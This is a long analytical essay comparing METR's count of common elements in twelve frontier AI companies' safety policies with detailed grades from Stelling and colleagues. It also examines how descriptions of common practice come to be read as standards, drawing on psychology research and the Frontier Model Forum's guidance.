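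Some of the older ideas about risk management also need changing before they fit frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out the challenges that frontier AI introduces at each standard step of risk management and the problems that remain open. It leaves out two responses that general standards allow, transferring a risk to someone else and accepting it, because neither reduces harm. Insuring against an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, wouldn't make one any less likely.

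The objection is much stronger against a criterion that asks companies to state the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened than against one that asks for an internal audit or a board risk committee. Companies can set up the latter without inventing anything, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such arrangements have a long history elsewhere. On probabilities, the rubrics could even conflict. A company that promised to keep the annual chance of losing control of its models below some figure would gain marks from Stelling and colleagues. It might lose marks for feasibility under the rubric of Alaga and colleagues, where graders consider whether the science needed to meet a commitment exists yet.

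But AI products aren't any safer because the industry is new. If graders lowered the standard to whatever a new industry could manage, a high grade would only mean that a company was doing well for a new industry. That might be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the policy was adequate. Graders would probably do better to keep the demanding criteria and say which of them nobody yet knows how to meet.

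### Why graders disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute has also rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta overall.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the evidence. They read only the policies, and found that Meta's had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases. The other graders also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards, which describe a model and its test results. On this view, the assessments complement each other because they measure different things. This convincingly explains the large gap at AI Lab Watch, since a company can do a great deal of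 safety research and still write a vague policy.

It is less convincing for the grades of July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- on safety frameworks alone. Some of the difference may come from the documents, since both companies had published new versions by then. Meta's new framework had replaced an instruction to stop development at its critical threshold with one to "Develop with Mitigations". But Google DeepMind had also dropped its language about pausing, and the reviewers criticised both companies for this.

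The two groups of graders also praised many of the same things. Both credited Meta for its threat modelling, and both credited Google DeepMind for using security levels from RAND, a US research organisation, to specify how well it should protect model weights. The order of the two companies may therefore depend largely on how much each strength counts. In Stelling's scores, a small change in weighting would reverse it. Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, and Meta scored higher on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the others, Google DeepMind would score higher overall.

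A single criterion could do the same. Defining a risk tolerance in words is worth about 2.3% of the total, and Meta scored 75% on it while Google DeepMind scored 10%. That difference contributes about 1.5 points, which is more than Meta's whole lead. Google DeepMind had lost marks on this criterion during the study, when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 and made several thresholds less precise. For example, a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research had mentioned doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but the new version referred only to "historical rates".

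## The same twelve policies, described and graded

Google DeepMind's switch to version 3.0 also matters because comparing the counts in METR's December 2025 report with Stelling and colleagues' grades would mean little if the two teams had read different texts. They seem to have read the same ones. Both teams used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the second version of OpenAI's, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and xAI's August 2025 policy. For the other eight companies, the passages that both teams quote have the same wording.

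One of the graders' comments reflects an older version of a policy. In their summary of each company's strengths, they praise Google DeepMind for involving three named councils in its risk decisions, although version 3.0 no longer names them. But the score seems to reflect the newer version, because they gave the company only 10% for having a committee that advises management on risk.

### Elements and grades side by side

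| Company | Elements in METR's count (of 9) | Missing elements | Grade from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | None | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | None | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | None | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | None | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency | 16% |
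| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, evaluation frequency | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency | 8% |

The two orders largely agree. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.89 if tied companies share a rank. The agreement does not depend on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were likely to do well on the list of elements because it came from their policies. Without those three companies, the correlation is about 0.90.

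So the count does carry some information. All six companies with nine elements scored at least 18%, and none of the others scored more than that. This is probably because companies that write more about safety tend to cover more elements and score higher. Adding a missing element wouldn't necessarily raise a company's grade much.

The count doesn't distinguish between the top six policies. They all have nine elements, but their grades run from 18% to 34%, more than half of the whole range in the table. The count leaves out much of what separates Anthropic from Microsoft, whose grades are 16 points apart. Almost 5 of those points come from risk identification, for which METR has no element, and another 6 come from governance, which falls mostly under the single element of accountability. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its safety policy and a trust outside the board that receives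 its safety reports. Microsoft's policy describes no body comparable to the trust. Microsoft did better in a few areas, such as internal audit and naming executives who are responsible for particular risks.

Other graders also see differences between companies with the same count. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The order matches the table's, but this is only weak support because the index covers much more than policies and the companies had revised their policies by then.

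Lower in the rankings, the two measures sometimes order companies differently. NVIDIA has two fewer elements than Magic but scored 5 points higher, mainly because of governance. For example, it promises regular safety drills and interviews its engineers about early signs of risk. Neither adds to the element count once a company has credit for accountability.

Policies with the same overall grade can also differ a lot. NVIDIA and xAI both scored 16%, but xAI scored much higher on risk identification (22% to 14%) and much lower on risk treatment (5% to 14%). xAI's policy sets out step by step how someone might misuse AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which the graders considered the best example of its kind. But it contains very little about how the company would protect its models from theft, so the equal grades could mislead someone worried about stolen weights.

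### Why 82% and 18% can both be right

The twelve policies fill 89 of the 108 cells in METR's table, or 82%, while the median grade from Stelling and colleagues is 18%. These percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them does not mean that the two sources disagree about how much of what it should do the industry has done.

A company gets full credit for an element once its policy has a passage that fits the definition. A policy gets 100% on one of the graders' criteria only if it meets the criterion to the highest possible standard, and 25% if it partially addresses the criterion, with limited information. A policy that partially addressed all 65 criteria in this way would get 25% overall, and it would probably have all nine elements. The average grade of the six policies with nine elements happens to be exactly 25%.

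The percentages also differ in that the 82% is a mean and the 18% is a median. The median company has eight and a half of the nine elements, or 94%, so the gap between the medians is even wider.

The two studies also weight the contents of a policy differently. About a third of the total grade depends on identifying risks and setting a risk tolerance, neither of which is an element in the count. Updating, an element all twelve policies have, appears in the rubric only as one example of a good risk culture, a criterion worth less than 1% of the total. A company that added a sentence about updating its policy would therefore gain one of the nine elements in the count but barely raise its grade.

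Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a policy describes a process, and that they can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold that was far too high, or for promising an audit by people who lacked the necessary expertise. So Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that its policy is a third of the way to being adequate, or that it is nearly twice as safe as Microsoft's. Both teams judged what companies wrote, but the graders demanded much more detail.

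### The same element, counted and graded

Most of the nine elements have a fairly close equivalent in the rubric, so readers can check how the policies that include an element scored on the same topic. The table combines the two halting elements because the graders scored them together, and it omits updating because no criterion matches it closely enough.

| Element | Policies with it | Closest match in the rubric | Scores of policies with it | Scores of policies without it |
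|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Thresholds defined in words | 25–50% | 10% |
| Model weight security | 11 | Security measures | 0–74% | 0% |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Safeguards against misuse | 10–40% | No such policies |
| Halting development or deployment | 11 | Putting development on hold | 10–50% | 0% |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | Matching the efforts of likely attackers | 25–90% | 0% |
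| Evaluation frequency | 9 | Evaluation frequency | 0–100% | 0% |
| Accountability | 12 | All governance criteria together | 7–49% | No such policies |

When METR did not find an element in a policy, Stelling and colleagues never gave that policy more than 10% on the matching criterion, so an absence in METR's count is a fairly reliable sign of a low score. The presence of an element is a much weaker guide, because policies in which METR found it scored anywhere from 0% to 100%.

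The count works best for elicitation. All seven policies that include it scored at least 25%, and the five that don't scored zero. This may be because it is hard to write about elicitation without saying something specific, for example that the company will test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

**Evaluation frequency.** Nine of the twelve policies have this element, but four of those nine scored 10% or less on it. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored zero. The three policies without the element also scored 10% or less, making seven in total.

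The count's definition requires concrete timelines of "when and how often" a company will run its tests. These four companies say when but not how often. Amazon, for example, promises to test its models during training, before deployment and before any major update. The graders wanted both a fixed interval and a trigger based on how much computing power was used in training. Anthropic got 100% for having both. It tests again after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months' worth of improvements to how people use the model. Naver had the second-lowest overall grade but got 90% here for testing every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

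An interval is worth having because people find better ways to prompt a model and connect it to tools after its release, so it can become more dangerous without any update from the company. But a zero for Amazon seems too harsh. On the graders' scale, zero means that a policy doesn't mention the topic, and Amazon's does. A score of 25% would be easier to defend, though it would add only about 0.3 points to the company's total.

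**Model weight security.** Amazon's and xAI's policies both have this element. Amazon scored 74% for almost three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored zero. It wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" that would stop a motivated thief without state backing, but gave hardly any detail. Naver, which wrote nothing on the subject, also scored zero. xAI got 25% on a separate criterion for stating what its security should achieve. That seems fair, since others can at least hold the company to a stated goal.

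**Halting.** The grades are not obviously better than the count here. METR credits Google DeepMind with both halting elements and xAI with only one, but xAI scored 50% on putting development on hold and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Google DeepMind's low score makes sense, because the company lists conditions under which it would consider a risk acceptable and leaves readers to infer that it would otherwise stop. But xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if running it would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues call this heavily hedged, and their method is supposed to mark down words like "may". It is hard to see why xAI's promise earned the same score as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its Critical thresholds until it has specified good enough safeguards.

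**Accountability.** All twelve policies have this element, but the median score is 0% for each of three measures: having an executive risk officer, having a management committee dedicated to risk, and involving internal auditors. A company can have some oversight without any of these arrangements, so the results are consistent.

Companies did much better on another governance criterion, explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. So most policies say who makes the decision but not who could independently challenge it. According to Cohere's entry in the count, the chief executive has delegated the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist. This is reasonably clear, but it wouldn't help much if the chief scientist was wrong. Cohere scored 7% on governance, the lowest of the twelve.

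### What changed when companies revised their policies

Google DeepMind's policy had all nine elements in both March and December 2025, although version 3.0 had replaced version 2.0 in between. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of the two versions and found that several changes, in addition to the vaguer threshold for AI research, lowered the company's scores.

| Topic | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
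|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists the evidence to use, such as misuse incidents and further tests | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| The written case that a model is safe enough | "Will be updated" through further testing and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Weapons threshold | Mentions specific dangers, such as a self-replicating agent | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
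| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One, without them |
| Competitors | No provision | Can justify deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |
| Oversight | Names three councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The policy would still have all its elements, including thresholds, mitigations and a form of oversight, but these changes would make it harder for outsiders to show that the company had broken it.

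Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for the changes. The old benchmarks might have been poor guides to danger, and the three councils might still be doing the same work. The graders accept that a company can simplify its public document while strengthening what it does internally. They object that Google DeepMind didn't explain the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards. Their comparison lists only changes that lowered scores, though version 3.0 is the only one of the twelve policies to cover all four risk areas the graders suggest, including harmful manipulation.

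For xAI, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Its draft policy of February 2025 had five elements and its full policy of August 2025 had six, but the full policy weakened several promises. xAI had committed in the draft to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the full policy says only that it may give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so. These changes lowered its scores for third-party checks, emergency procedures and information sharing.

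The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already exceeded them in tests of its hacking abilities. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. Breaking a promise like this doesn't change the count or the grade, because both depend only on what is in the policy.

Overall grades are not very sensitive to revisions either. The graders' organisation, SaferAI, also used 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100% in an earlier round of ratings, published in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind scored 20% in that round and xAI scored 18%. After the revisions, Google DeepMind still had 20% and xAI had 16%. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point over the same period without changing their policies, perhaps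 because of rounding or because the graders reconsidered some scores. A two-point drop is therefore barely distinguishable from noise. To know whether a policy has become weaker, readers need to look at the individual criteria or, preferably, the policy's text.

### The best of every policy

To gauge how far companies could realistically improve on these low grades, Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling. This is the score an imaginary policy would get if it combined the best-scoring provision from any company on each criterion.

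Suppose that there are only three companies and three criteria, all with equal weight:

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 75% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Testing | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Oversight | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall | 25% | 20% | 15% | 50% |

The best company scores 25%, but the peer ceiling is 50% because each company is good at something different. If Company A copied B's provisions on testing and C's on oversight, it would double its score without inventing anything.

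For the twelve real policies, the peer ceiling is 54%, which is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic, the highest-scoring company. Some of the best provisions come from companies that did badly overall. Cohere has the lowest grade but the highest score for explaining how it prioritises severe and probable risks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, the five that the graders consider to be at the frontier.

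The scope for copying varies a lot between the four dimensions:

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

Governance has the most room for improvement. A company could combine G42's management risk committee with OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's protections for employees who report problems. In risk analysis, even the best provisions are weak, possibly because good methods don't exist yet.

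Although some company has already made each of these promises, the peer ceiling doesn't show that one company could keep all of them at once. Each takes resources to keep, and some may suit one company's structure better than another's. The graders point out that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's promise of annual external audits, for instance, would cost more at a company that released powerful models every few months.

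The 54% figure is probably also a little too high. Many scores are borderline, and taking the highest of twelve tends to pick out those where the graders were generous. Adding another company could raise the figure but never lower it, even if its policy was terrible.

A company could quickly copy the strongest passages from its peers' policies and score far higher than Anthropic, but the copied provisions would help only if the company acted on them. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could substantially improve safety, but they note that this assumes better policies reduce risk, which they did not test.

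On some criteria, companies have nothing to copy from each other. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A company could make this commitment in one sentence, without any new science. Because none has, it adds nothing to the peer ceiling, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still be free to suppress an unwelcome report.

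## How a description can come to be read as a standard

Gaps that every company shares are easier to overlook if people use what companies have in common as the test of a good policy. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. A catalogue of policies singles out some elements as common.
2. Readers slide from "common" to "recommended".
3. People who need a standard, and have none, take up the catalogue.
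4. They then judge policies by how closely they match it.

An official choosing between AI models from Cohere and Microsoft might want to know which company has the better safety policy. METR's catalogue lists all nine common elements for Microsoft's policy and four for Cohere's, so the official might conclude that Microsoft's is better. This is probably right, since Stelling and colleagues also gave Microsoft the higher grade. But Cohere could erase the difference by adding a vague sentence on each of the five missing elements, and an official relying on the catalogue would then have no reason to prefer either policy.

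All four premises have to hold for this to happen, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### METR found what it had recommended

METR's catalogue is meant to single out common elements. METR also stresses that "each policy is unique" and that some differ substantially from others, noting that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most companies do. The quotations in the catalogue support this. But the differences get a paragraph in the introduction, while the common elements appear in the title, the headings and the main table, so a hurried reader will probably remember the common elements.

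METR had also recommended much the same elements before it found them in companies' policies. Its 2023 proposal listed five key components of a good policy, which cover all nine elements.

| What METR recommended in 2023 | Matching elements in the December 2025 catalogue |
|---|---|
| Limits: which observations would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling | Capability thresholds |
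| Protections: which protective measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risks | Model weight security, deployment mitigations |
| Evaluation: how the developer will promptly catch early warning signs | Capability elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly | Halting deployment, halting development |
| Accountability: how the developer ensures that it keeps its commitments, that others can check, and that it doesn't change the policy in a rushed or opaque way | Accountability, updating |

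The companies' policies share these elements because METR's proposal inspired the first policy and the Seoul commitments later included many of them. The companies' agreement is therefore weak evidence that these are the right elements. It would be much stronger evidence if the twelve companies had each worked out independently how to manage severe risks and had all arrived at capability thresholds.

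The circularity is only partial, however, because the twelve policies don't all follow METR's recommendations. Only seven include elicitation, and only eight have conditions for halting development. METR also gave reasons for its components in 2023, and the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on how many companies agree with them.

The larger problem is that the catalogue's elements are less demanding than METR's 2023 recommendations. METR recommended then that outsiders be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and that third parties have opportunities to criticise the policy. Under the catalogue, a company gets credit for accountability if it states an intention to set up oversight. METR also worried in 2023 that companies might change their policies too hastily, but the catalogue's element on revisions mainly requires that they intend to make changes.

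A company could have all nine elements without making a commitment that METR suggested early on. METR accepted that a company might sometimes keep scaling because its rivals were even more dangerous, but it wanted such a company to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe.

So anyone who used the catalogue as a standard would be using a lower one than METR had proposed. Even when there was only one policy to consider, people had trouble distinguishing it from what had been recommended. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained in a comment quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that people kept conflating Anthropic's actual policy with the "platonic ideal" that some METR staff had in mind.

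### From "common" to "recommended"

Several English words make it easy to move from what companies do to what they should do. A "norm" can be an average or a rule. "Standard" can describe a feature that car buyers get without asking or a safety test that a car can fail. "Best practice" is even easier to misread, because it sounds like a judgement of quality but people often use it for whatever well-regarded organisations currently do. Even taken literally, it means only the best of existing practices. For example, none of the twelve policies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so the best practice among them on that point is to make no commitment.

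The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) calls public whistleblowing policies a "common best practice in safety-critical industries", which combines the claim that they are common with the claim that they are best. The institute also argues that these policies enable external scrutiny, a reason that would be just as good if hardly anyone had such a policy.

The philosopher David Hume described the underlying problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without explanation, start drawing conclusions about what ought to be. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, "Nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds" doesn't entail "a policy ought to have capability thresholds".

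A further premise could justify inferring what companies should do from what they commonly do, for instance that companies tend to keep the practices that work. That premise might be true, but a count of policies can't establish it, and readers who make the inference may not notice that they have relied on it.

Ian Hacking, a philosopher and historian of science, argued in *The Taming of Chance* (1990) that the word "normal" by itself links a description to a standard. It comes from the Latin word for a carpenter's square, and in geometry a normal line is at a right angle to another, where "right" can also mean "correct". In the nineteenth century, doctors began to explain disease as a departure from the body's normal state, and the philosopher Auguste Comte extended the idea from bodies to societies. People could then use "normal" both for how things usually are and for how they ought to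 be.

Hacking contrasted two attitudes to the normal. The sociologist Émile Durkheim saw it as the healthy condition, while the statistician Francis Galton saw it as mediocre and something to improve on. A reader of METR's counts who shared Durkheim's attitude would see the three policies without capability thresholds as unhealthy, and one who shared Galton's would see the nine with thresholds as merely average and ask how to do better. The argument about catalogues depends on the assumption that most readers are closer to Durkheim.

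### What the experiments show

Psychologists have tested whether people mix up the two meanings. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 American adults about 20 everyday matters, such as hours of television per day. Some participants estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and the rest said what was normal.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
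| Sugary drinks per week | 9.67 | 3.52 | 7.30 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |

In 14 of the 20 cases, the amount people considered normal fell between the average and the ideal. The size of the effect varied a lot. People's idea of a normal number of lies was much closer to the ideal than to the average, but their idea of a normal amount of bullying was almost exactly the average.

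In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 fictional hunting tools of different lengths, each with a letter grade for how well it worked. They then asked some to draw a normal tool and others to draw an average one. Those who drew a normal tool moved its length towards the best-graded lengths, while those who drew an average tool did not, and if anything moved slightly the other way.

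These results show that "normal" implies some approval, so a reader who hears that thresholds are normal may take this partly as praise. They don't show that people infer what is good from what is common, because Bear and Knobe measured the opposite influence, that of ideals on judgements of normality. The difference between the two groups in the tool experiment also suggests that wording matters. METR's "common" is probably closer to "average" than to "normal", so it is a safer choice than "standard" or "best practice" would have been.

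Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) tested more directly whether people move from "is" to "ought". According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, they told participants about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as the food they ate and the games they played. The participants then judged individuals who broke the pattern, such as a Hibble who played with toys that Glerks typically played with.

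The researchers compared children aged 4 to 6, 7 to 9, and 10 to 13 with adults. Children in all three age ranges thought it was bad for individuals to behave unlike their group. This tendency declined with age, and the adults did not share it. The children were also more lenient when the researchers had described particular individuals instead of whole groups.

This counts against the argument about catalogues, because the people who read safety policies are adults. But adults may have been tolerant because it matters little which toys a Hibble plays with. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of the research, Cecilia Heyes concludes that adults as well as children conflate what is common with what is allowed or required. In one study she cites, adults from 30 European countries tended to find questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, more justifiable if they thought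 it was more frequent. This is only a correlation, and people might also overestimate how common a behaviour is because they don't mind it.

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, offer an explanation for why people infer that what is common is what ought to be done. They suggest that when people wonder why something is common, they usually think first of features of the thing itself. For example, they might think that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. The custom then seems inevitable, which makes it easy to conclude that people ought to give roses. The custom actually has more to do with which flowers sellers could import in bulk in February.

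In one of their five studies, 122 adults read factual passages about common American habits, such as eating pizza, and rated from 1 to 9 whether things should be that way. Those who preferred explanations like the beauty of roses tended to approve more strongly (a correlation of 0.30). In another study, of 267 adults, the researchers first exposed half to strongly worded claims that various customs came from marketing or historical accident. That group's average approval was 5.45, compared with 5.78 in the control group.

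History can explain why so many policies have capability thresholds. METR proposed them, Anthropic adopted them and governments then asked sixteen companies to do the same. The more obvious explanation is that thresholds are a good way to manage risk. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, readers who know the history should be a little less inclined to treat thresholds as obligatory.

But the effect was small, and it is hard to know how far any of this applies to safety policies. People may approve of pizza because they like it, not because it is common. Tworek and Cimpian also report that the link with people's explanations didn't appear when they used a weaker contrast between common and uncommon behaviours. Readers might therefore be more likely to treat updating as a standard, since all twelve policies include it, than elicitation, which only seven include. Nobody seems to have tested whether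 people who read METR's catalogue conclude that its elements are recommended.

Readers can conclude that a policy should contain the common elements, or that a policy containing them is good enough. The first conclusion is often reasonable, and METR presumably believes something like it, since it recommended the components in 2023. The second is a much worse mistake, because a company can have an element and still get a grade of zero for it, as Amazon did for evaluation frequency.

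### People who need a standard

The third premise is that people who need a standard use the catalogue as one because they have nothing better. Companies did need one when METR published its first catalogue in August 2024, because thirteen of the sixteen that had signed the Seoul commitments still had to write a detailed policy and had less than six months to do it. METR presented the passages it quoted as expanding on the "high-level objectives" of those commitments, which is what a company in this position would want.

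People who want to judge policies have a similar problem. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should get as models improve. In 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, openly based a minimum standard for safeguards on what developers already do. It presented this standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* as the first shared bar for every frontier model.

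It is harder to show that anyone has used METR's catalogue in this way. If companies had treated it as a checklist, their policies should contain nearly everything on it. But of the eight companies that published their first policy after the catalogue appeared, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements. The elements in the other five policies may come as much from the Seoul commitments as from METR's catalogue.

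The best evidence is the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on the components of safety frameworks, published soon after METR's first catalogue. The Forum based the brief on the Seoul commitments, its members' published policies and expert advice. It calls the result a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and says other approaches may emerge, but by the end of the brief it calls the result "guidance" for companies that want to write their own frameworks.

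The brief's passage on thresholds moves from description to recommendation. The Forum first observes that capability thresholds "have largely been used" as a proxy for risk, then calls their use "current best practice". In the next paragraph, it writes that safety frameworks "should define clear capability or risk thresholds".

The middle step is the weakest, because the Forum seems to use "best" to mean little more than "usual". It doesn't argue that capability thresholds work better than the alternatives, and it notes in the same sentence that this is an area of active research and that companies might instead define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of harm.

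The final "should" is easier to defend. The Forum cites the corresponding part of the Seoul commitments in a footnote, so the recommendation is based on a promise many companies had already made. The recommendation is also broader than common practice, because it allows either capability or risk thresholds. If the Forum had just turned common practice into a rule, it would have required capability thresholds.

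Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum relies more on consensus. It writes that frameworks should analyse the risks of weapons development and cyberattacks, but leaves out increasingly autonomous AI systems and other possible risks because it says there is "not broad consensus yet" about what further areas to include. This reflects what companies agree on, but a company could reasonably want to know whether the danger is real.

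This passage also shows that the Forum didn't just copy METR. The three policies in METR's first catalogue all covered autonomous replication and automated AI research, so a list of their common elements would have included both. The Forum may have been more cautious because it also spoke for members that had not yet published a policy.

A later report by the Frontier Model Forum does include advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum calls the report a survey of common practice, but also writes that consensus is emerging around domains that "warrant inclusion" in companies' frameworks: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. According to the report, each member's framework covered at least two of the three. METR's December 2025 catalogue lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta, a member, so the consensus was not complete.

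This time, however, the Forum gives reasons that don't depend on consensus. It argues that a risk belongs in these frameworks if AI makes it worse than existing tools do and there is a credible path to harm that could be severe, large-scale, and either sudden or irreversible. A critic could use the same tests to argue for including a risk that no company covers.

The Forum also recognises that comparing companies with each other can lower standards. It warns that if developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, acceptable risk can gradually rise through "risk creep". Policies could weaken in a similar way if each company judged its own by what the others had published.

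The brief refers to METR twice, citing the 2023 proposal as early thinking about safety frameworks and recommending the catalogue for examples of how companies describe each component. This shows that people at the Forum knew the catalogue and found it useful, but not that they took their recommendations from it. An earlier version of METR's index of policies listed the catalogue and the brief next to each other as resources. A company that consulted both would find that they broadly agree, and might not realise how much they had in common to begin with.

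### What a disclaimer can do

METR has tried to prevent some of these misunderstandings. It states on its index page that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance. The same page links to two example frameworks that METR wrote, one of them for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. METR calls these drafts "illustrative only" and says they "do not represent recommendations".

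METR declines to endorse the policies, but it doesn't deny that their common elements are worth having. Such a denial would be odd given its 2023 recommendations. Its statement does help guard against the more dangerous conclusion that a policy is good enough because it contains those elements.

The disclaimer on the example drafts is harder to make effective. Whoever writes an example has to choose its sections, and a company that adapts it will probably keep most of them because that is easier than starting again. Just below the drafts, METR also makes a useful offer to support AI companies that are exploring safety policies. METR can consistently offer examples without insisting on them, but to a small company with no risk specialists, an example from the organisation that introduced the idea will look a lot like advice.

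Disclaimers also tend to get lost when people pass information on. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, then summarised this as a Glerk would when teaching a child. Other participants then summarised the summaries. The share who wrote only an instruction for Glerks, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", rose from 9% in the first round to 44% by the fourth.

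The comparison with METR's catalogue is loose, because that text was a warning rather than a count of what most people do. But the participants left out the reason for the warning and the group it applied to, the kinds of detail that a disclaimer supplies. Someone who reads on a slide that "most frontier safety policies include capability thresholds" will not see METR's note that each policy is unique, let alone a statement on a different page.

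Readers would probably be more likely to repeat a caveat if METR put it in the table. For instance, in the row for halting development, METR could write that eight policies include the element, with conditions ranging from specific triggers to "when necessary". This would take more space, but anyone who copied the row would copy the caveat too.

### Judging policies by the match

The last premise, that people judge policies by how well they match the catalogue, has the least support. None of the main graders scores companies on METR's nine elements. The Federation of American Scientists came closest in 2024, when it took some of its criteria from the two policies it was assessing.

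A clearer example is *Responsible Scaling*, in which Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues evaluated Anthropic's first policy against the British government's 2023 guidance. The government had offered its suggestions only as promising or emerging, but the paper described them as a list of "best practices" and the most detailed guidance of its kind available. They then became the test that a real policy had to pass, partly because there was little else to use.

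This supports the general worry about lists but not the specific worry about catalogues of common practice, because the government wrote its guidance as advice, before there was much common practice to summarise. It was reasonable for others to check whether companies had followed it.

People may also use METR's catalogue as an informal checklist without publishing the results. An investor or journalist could count the elements in a policy in a few minutes, whereas applying 65 criteria takes days. Such informal use seems plausible, but there is little public evidence of how often it happens.

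The published grades suggest that detailed graders give little credit for matching the industry. Even the peer ceiling, which goes far beyond common practice, is only 51% or 54%, depending on the version of Stelling and colleagues' study.

Graders sometimes use common practice as a benchmark, but they tend to take it from outside the AI industry. When the Future of Life Institute called public whistleblowing policies a common best practice, it was comparing AI companies with other safety-critical industries. Nearly all of the companies it assessed in 2025 fell short, since only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it did so after press reports about terms that stopped people from criticising the company. If the institute had compared the companies only with each other, those that had published nothing would have looked normal.

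## When common practice counts in law

Legislators can turn common practice into a duty that the state enforces, which a catalogue cannot do. California did this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September. The European Commission took a different approach with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Judges faced a similar problem long before AI, when companies defended themselves by pointing out that their competitors were no more careful.

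### Describing an approach and following it

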